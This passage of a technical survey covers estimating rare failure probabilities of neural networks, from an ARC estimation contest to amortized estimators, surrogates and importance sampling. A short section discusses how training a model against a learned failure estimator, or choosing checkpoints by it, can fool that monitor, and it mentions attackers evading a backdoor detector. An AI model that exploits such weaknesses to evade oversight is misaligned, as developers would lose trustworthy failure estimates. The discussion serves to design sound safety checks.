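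The highest-placed entries don't settle the question. Two scores that once led the public board, 9.5 × 10⁻¹¹ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁹, were better than any published technique could explain. jamesrahenry notes that both disappeared in a final rescoring in August, without a technical explanation. The entry left in first place, by the contestant ednacob, scored 1.85 × 10⁻⁸, about 35 times better than plain sampling. ednacob had not published the method by then, so it is unclear whether it involved learning.

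### Wider, shallower networks

The Alignment Research Center had expected the best algorithms to avoid sampling entirely. After the best Phase 1 algorithms used some sampling, the organisers changed the networks to favour calculation over sampling. The new networks have 16 layers of 1,024 neurons (AIcrowd, *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, 2026).

jamesrahenry, in a forum reply to keenanpepper, compared plain sampling with a simple calculation that had no fitted parts, using the same amount of arithmetic for each. Their typical squared errors were about equal on networks of the Phase 1 size, but the calculation's error was about an eighth of sampling's on networks of the Phase 2 size. The calculation's advantage grew with network width and shrank with depth.

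More elaborate calculations did far better. In *Everything we tried*, 504aldo reports a September score of 5.4 × 10⁻⁹, about 200 times better than sampling and good enough for roughly tenth place. The method tracks third-order cumulants and approximates some fourth-order ones.

Learning had a small but useful role here. Most of the fourth-order information was roughly proportional to the covariances, with a different constant at each layer. Adding this information, using 16 constants fitted on just eight networks, roughly halved the squared error, from 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ to 2.3 × 10⁻⁸. Finding the proportionality mattered more than fitting the constants precisely, since raising them all by 10% increased the error by only 2.3%.

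504aldo also rebuilt Team Puffi's early-layer calculation for the new networks, with 144 fitted coefficients. The coefficients reduced the error by a factor of only 1.07, and the rebuilt method was far less accurate than 504aldo's own.

### Which corrections worked

In this contest, some small learned corrections to hand-designed methods helped, but learned models that fully replaced those methods lost. Not every small correction helped much. For example, simple models for correcting 504aldo's final output improved it by a factor of only 1.01.

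pscamillo found a similar limit with decision-tree models that predicted the calculation's errors from statistics of each neuron. At layer 2 these models explained 94% of the variation in the errors, but by the last layers they explained none. At the final layer, one of them made the estimates slightly worse, and models trained on shuffled labels did just as well as models trained on the real ones.

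Most of the corrections that worked either used a fitted constant that was nearly the same for every network, such as the factor of 0.992, or started in the earlier layers, where errors are still predictable, and were carried forward through the network's own weights. Pepper, Liston and Team Puffi took the second approach. jamesrahenry draws a similar distinction between corrections fitted along the whole calculation, which tended to work, and local patches, which did not.

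The pattern has exceptions. Pepper trained models to improve the third-cumulant estimates inside the calculation. The estimates became considerably more accurate, but the final answer barely improved. A builder should therefore judge a learned correction by the final error after retraining, even if it clearly improves the quantity it was meant to correct.

Fitted constants are attractive for rare events because they need few labelled networks, but fitting them would be harder than it was in the contest. Each network in Phase 1 supplied 256 labelled neurons in its last layer alone, so pscamillo's 80 training networks gave about 20,000 labels. With one rare event per network, they would give only 80. The contest's labels were also accurate enough to reveal a bias of 0.8%. If each label had an independent error of 10%, averaging about 160 of them would only reduce the uncertainty to about 0.8%,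 the same size as the bias.

### How far the contest can be trusted

Contestants measured almost all of these effects themselves, often on few networks, and some of their measurements conflict. Team Puffi found that adding one more set of directions to its sampler lowered the error by 19%, but another contestant, ely2sh, measured a gain of about 0.9% from the same change. The scores are more dependable because one grader produced them all. However, they come from the public boards, and in Phase 1 a team could submit 50 entries a day and keep the best. AIcrowd awards the prizes after running the chosen entries on new networks, and a participant posted that the winners would be announced on 15 November. The organisers also promised a report comparing the methods.

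Language models did much of the work, which the rules encouraged. Claude Opus 5 wrote the text of Pepper's paper, ran the tests that switched off parts of the method, and is listed as a co-author. Claude also wrote all of 504aldo's estimator code, and jamesrahenry's survey is partly machine-written. Few of the measurements have been independently replicated, though the use of language models doesn't make them wrong. Relying on these models may also have narrowed the range of methods, since one contestant suspected that they were leading everyone to similar designs.

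The choice of random networks matters most for rare-event estimation, and it could bias the comparison either way. It favours learned estimators because the training and test networks came from the same simple distribution, so the estimators were never tested on an unfamiliar architecture or mechanism. But random weights also suit cumulant propagation. They contain no triggers or other learned structure, so the comparison didn't test whether a learned estimator could recognise such structure in a trained network.

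## Deciding whether training an estimator pays

Anyone who can make good labels can already estimate the probability, and could use the same method directly on the network they care about. Training an estimator on those labels makes sense only if someone wants many more estimates than there are labels.

### The break-even point

Suppose a direct method, such as importance sampling or splitting, takes c runs of the network per estimate. A builder uses it to make N training labels, spends T on training, and then gets Q estimates from the trained estimator at e each. Training pays when

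Nc + T + Qe < Qc, or Q > (Nc + T)/(c − e).

If T and e are small, this reduces to Q > N.

Suppose there are N = 10,000 training networks and each label takes c = 2²⁰ runs, or about a million. That is 16 times what an ideal splitting chain needs at a probability of 10⁻⁹, to allow for slow random walks. The labels then take 1.05 × 10¹⁰ runs. Suppose also that one learned estimate takes as much computation as 1,000 runs. Training on one network takes about three times as much as an estimate because it includes a backward pass, so 100 passes over the 10,000 networks make T equal to 3 × 10⁹ runs. The break-even point is about 12,900 estimates.

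| Use | Estimates | Runs, direct method | Runs, learned estimator | Training the estimator takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing finished models | 100 | 1.05 × 10⁸ | 1.35 × 10¹⁰ | 129 times more |
| Screening checkpoints | 100,000 | 1.05 × 10¹¹ | 1.36 × 10¹⁰ | 7.7 times less |
| One estimate per training step | 1,000,000 | 1.05 × 10¹² | 1.45 × 10¹⁰ | 72 times less |

The last row assumes that the developer needs an estimate at every step. If the developer needed one only every 100 steps, there would be only 10,000 estimates, and the direct method would take less computation.

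The break-even point depends mainly on the labels, which take most of the compute. Noisy labels are acceptable if they are unbiased, and using labels of 2¹⁶ runs each would lower the break-even point to about 3,500 estimates. A developer who already has 10,000 labels from earlier audits only has to train the estimator, which lowers the break-even point to about 2,900 estimates.

### Cheaper answers and rarer events

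This saving applies only to events that the direct method can label. If the smallest labeled probability is 10⁻⁹, a trained estimator may reproduce the labels with a thousandth of the computation, but its output for an event of probability 10⁻¹⁵ is still an extrapolation. Such outputs don't count as a benefit of amortization, however many queries the builders plan to make.

Pooling noisy labels is a partial exception. If the networks fail in similar ways, pooling lets the estimator cover events too rare for any one label to measure, but only while the pooled labels still contain positives.

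### Evidence from Bayesian inference

Statisticians have measured these savings on the related task of finding which parameter values could have produced a dataset. The direct method, Markov chain Monte Carlo, repeats a long random walk for every dataset. In *Amortized Bayesian Workflow*, Li, Vehtari and colleagues (2024) trained a network to give the answer immediately, and used slower methods where a check rejected the network's answer. On four problems with 1,000 to 15,000 datasets each, the whole procedure was 5 to 120 times faster than running the direct method on every dataset.

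Training took between 0.8 and 85 minutes. The direct method could have handled only about 12 to 110 datasets in that time. Training broke even after so few datasets because the labels took almost no computation to produce. A program draws parameters at random, simulates a dataset from them, and trains the network to infer the parameters from the dataset. The drawn parameters serve as the labels, so nobody has to solve the training examples. A rare-event estimator has this advantage only with networks built to have a known failure probability, such as those with planted triggers.

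The hard cases took most of the remaining time. In the largest problem, a model of human decision-making, the direct method handled 675 of the 15,000 datasets and took 526 of the 659 minutes. If a share r of the queries needs the direct method, the saving cannot exceed a factor of 1/r. Using the direct method for 5% of the million estimates in the table would reduce the saving from 72-fold to about 16-fold.

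That share depends on how closely the queries resemble the training data. When Li and colleagues drew 10,000 test datasets from the training distribution, their first check rejected 481. On another problem, they drew the test parameters from a wider range, and the check rejected 477 of 1,000.

### Labels that age

A network changes as it trains, so labels made from early checkpoints gradually stop representing the current one. Suppose the developer makes 1,000 fresh labels every 10,000 steps. Over a million steps this adds 100,000 labels to the original 10,000, and the saving falls from 72-fold to about 9-fold. Retraining the estimator reduces it further. The saving can't exceed the number of estimates obtained per label, so if the network changes so fast that each label is useful for only one or two estimates, training an estimator saves little or nothing.

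### The amortization gap

The break-even formula also assumes that the learned estimates are as accurate as the direct ones. They are usually less accurate, because one set of weights has to serve every instance. The *amortization gap* is the difference in accuracy between this shared estimator and the best model of the same kind fitted to a single instance. *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (2026) credits the concept to a 2018 paper by Cremer and colleagues.

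Training an estimator may not save compute if it is less accurate than the direct method. Suppose the direct method has an error of 10% and the learned estimator 30%. Sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, so the direct method can match the 30% error with a ninth of the runs. If the training labels stay the same, the break-even point rises from 12,900 estimates to about 117,000, and training an estimator to screen 100,000 checkpoints no longer saves compute.

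Better architectures can narrow the gap. *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* analyses a case in which the network summarises n data points by averaging them, and the gap shrinks roughly as 1/n. Including products of features in the summary makes the gap shrink roughly as 1/n². *Instance-Adaptive Parametrization for Amortized Variational Inference* (2026) instead adjusts the network's parameters for each instance, without a separate optimisation.

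The remaining gap may be widest for unusual instances. Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, studied networks that learn from synthetic datasets to make predictions on new ones. They found only a small overall gap between these predictions and a long Markov chain calculation, mainly at dataset sizes that were uncommon in training. Further tests suggested that part of the error persists in larger models. A builder who cares most about the rarest failures should therefore include plenty of them in the training set.

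Hülskamp and colleagues also found that separately trained copies disagreed, and that averaging them improved the predictions. Disagreement is a useful warning because measuring it requires no labels, but it reveals only the errors that differ between copies. If every label omitted the same mechanism, all the copies could give the same wrong probability.

### Optimising against the estimator

Choosing the network with the lowest estimate favours networks whose estimates are too low. Suppose the estimator's errors and the true probabilities of 100,000 checkpoints both follow normal distributions on a logarithmic scale, each with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude (a factor of about three). The lowest estimate will then be about 1,300 times below the typical one. Half of that difference, on the logarithmic scale, comes from estimation error, so the chosen checkpoint's true probability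 is about 36 times lower than a typical one's, and its estimate is about 36 times too low.

The remedy is to use the estimator only to make a shortlist. Applying the direct method to the 100 checkpoints with the lowest estimates adds less than 1% to the computation needed for the screening. The builder should report the direct method's estimates and discard the estimator's.

Training a model to lower its own estimate is riskier than choosing among finished checkpoints. Each step changes the weights to lower the estimate, whether or not failures become rarer. Training can also take the network far from anything in the estimator's training set. Gradient descent could then find the kind of weakness that let attackers evade Xu and colleagues' backdoor detector.

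Regular direct estimates can detect this. A thousand of them over the million training steps would add about 7% to the total computation. A growing difference between the direct and learned estimates would be a reason to stop. Some of these checks should use a different search method from the one that produced the labels.

### Engineering surrogates

Engineers face a similar choice when they estimate how often a structure or power grid will fail. In *A Machine-Learning-Based Importance Sampling Method to Compute Rare Event Probabilities*, Rao, Maulik and colleagues (2020) give the example of a simulation that takes ten minutes and an event of probability 10⁻³. Plain sampling would take two years to reach an accuracy of 10% if the simulations ran one after another.

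A common answer is to train a *surrogate*, a fast model that predicts the simulator's output for a given input. Because the surrogate is an input-level predictor, the engineer still has to average over inputs, but can run it as many times as needed. This removes almost all the sampling error, but the surrogate's prediction errors remain.

*Computing conservative probabilities of rare events with surrogates* (Bousquet, 2024) reviews attempts to make those mistakes raise the estimated failure probability rather than lower it. One method runs the surrogate and the simulator on fresh test inputs, finds the largest error that put the surrogate's prediction further from failure than the simulator's, and shifts all the surrogate's predictions towards failure by that amount. The resulting failure probability should be an upper bound.

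In tests with small neural networks, this "upper bound" was often below the true probability. For a true probability of 0.1, it was too low in 8% to 17% of cases, depending on the number of inputs. For a true probability of 10⁻³, it was too low in 18% to 34% of cases, although the average estimate was three to six times too high. The test problems had at most five inputs, and Bousquet notes that the probabilities studied in such research are much higher than those of severe industrial accidents.

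A theorem behind the method gives the number of simulator test runs needed to guarantee that the surrogate is safe. Bousquet calculates about 512 runs at a probability of 0.1 and 8,280 at 0.01. The same formula gives about 200 million at 10⁻⁶, where plain sampling could measure the probability to within 10% in 100 million. For rare events, this guarantee therefore takes more simulation than the surrogate was meant to save.

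### Letting the trained model propose

A safer design uses the trained model only to choose which inputs to try, then estimates the probability by ordinary importance sampling on the real system. The trained model's errors then mostly add noise to the estimate instead of bias. Rao and colleagues used their neural surrogate this way, only to build the proposal distribution. *Proposal-Guided Greedy Surrogate Refinement for PDE-Driven High-Dimensional Rare-Event Estimation* (2026) refines a surrogate mainly in the region that contributes most to the estimate, and the engineer can then run the true model for the final calculation.

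If correcting each of the million estimates in the earlier table took 10,000 runs of the real network, the saving would fall from 72-fold to 43-fold. That reduction would be modest if the proposal is good enough for 10,000 runs to suffice.

In *Amortized Monte Carlo Integration*, Goliński, Wood and Rainforth (2019) trained a network to produce such proposals for a whole family of problems. In one test, an unknown quantity x was normally distributed, and the network received a noisy measurement of x and a threshold. It proposed values of x for estimating the probability that x exceeded the threshold. A network trained in the usual way, to learn only which values of x were likely given the measurement, typically drew no samples above the threshold. A stronger alternative used the new proposals but divided by the total of the weights instead of estimating that total separately. It needed about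 1,000 times as many samples as the full method for the same accuracy. The full method's advantage was smaller in a five-dimensional version of the test.

Training such a network requires failing inputs but no probabilities, so it partly avoids the need for labels. However, the standard training objective has the same imbalance as log loss, because it weights each instance in proportion to its probability. Goliński and colleagues show that the builder can change this by dividing each instance's weight by any positive function of that instance. A rough estimate of the instance's probability would be a natural choice.

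A learned proposal can also save more compute than its training takes when it is used for only one event. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) adjust a copy of a language model until the event becomes common in its answers, then sample from the copy and reweight the samples. Because the event is too rare to guide the training, they use a substitute score, such as the average log-probability of a target word, and penalise the copy for moving too far from the original. The table gives their results for GPT-2 Small producing three particular words in order within ten tokens. They required 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true probability.

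| Probability | Plain samples needed | Samples needed after training | Saving in computation, including training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017-fold |
| 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 28,999 | 256 | 0.42-fold |
| 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4-fold |
| 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 521,040 | 512 | 7.6-fold |
| 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35-fold |

In every row, training and sampling together took about as much computation as 69,000 plain samples. Plain sampling needs about 3/p samples for this accuracy, so training saves computation only when the probability is below about 4 × 10⁻⁵. Gao and colleagues, who include the simulator runs used for training in their total, similarly recommend their method for probabilities of 10⁻⁴ or less. For single words with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, Yang and colleagues report a median 5,670-fold saving. These events had an informative substitute score,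 which a catastrophe may not have.

### When correction fails

Reweighting can correct for a proposal built from an approximation that gives the wrong probability, as in *Geometry-informed importance sampling for rare events* (2026), but it cannot account for failures that the proposal never samples.

Training can create this problem. Yang and colleagues found that when the penalty was too weak, the copy concentrated on the few kinds of answer that scored best on the substitute, and the estimates became far too low. To limit this, they adjust the penalty during training based on the effective sample size.

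A proposal can cover every failure and still produce importance weights with infinite variance. Suppose the event is a standard normal variable exceeding 5, and the proposal is a normal distribution centred on 5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. It gives every failing value some probability, but its tail falls so fast that the variance of the weights is infinite. The largest of 1,000 draws is usually around 5.32, and about 18% of the event's probability lies beyond that. *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) points out this problem and prevents it by restricting the final proposal to distributions that keep the variance of the weights finite. Aeckerle-Willems, Klebanov and Weissmann (2026), in *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions*, analyse another safeguard, mixing a fixed, broad distribution into the learned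 one, and derive error bounds that help choose how much to mix in.

Sometimes the weights show that a proposal is too poor to correct. Li and colleagues use the Pareto-k diagnostic, which measures how heavy the upper tail of the weights is. They switch to the direct method when k exceeds 0.7, because the number of draws needed for a reliable estimate soon becomes impractical above that value. *Amortized Bayesian Mixture Models* (2025) reports real datasets on which the trained network's answer was too far from the truth for reweighting to correct, and the diagnostic detected the problem. But the diagnostic, like the effective sample size, depends on observed weights.

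Correction also gives only limited protection against optimisation, because training a model to lower the corrected estimate does not penalise failures that the proposal misses.
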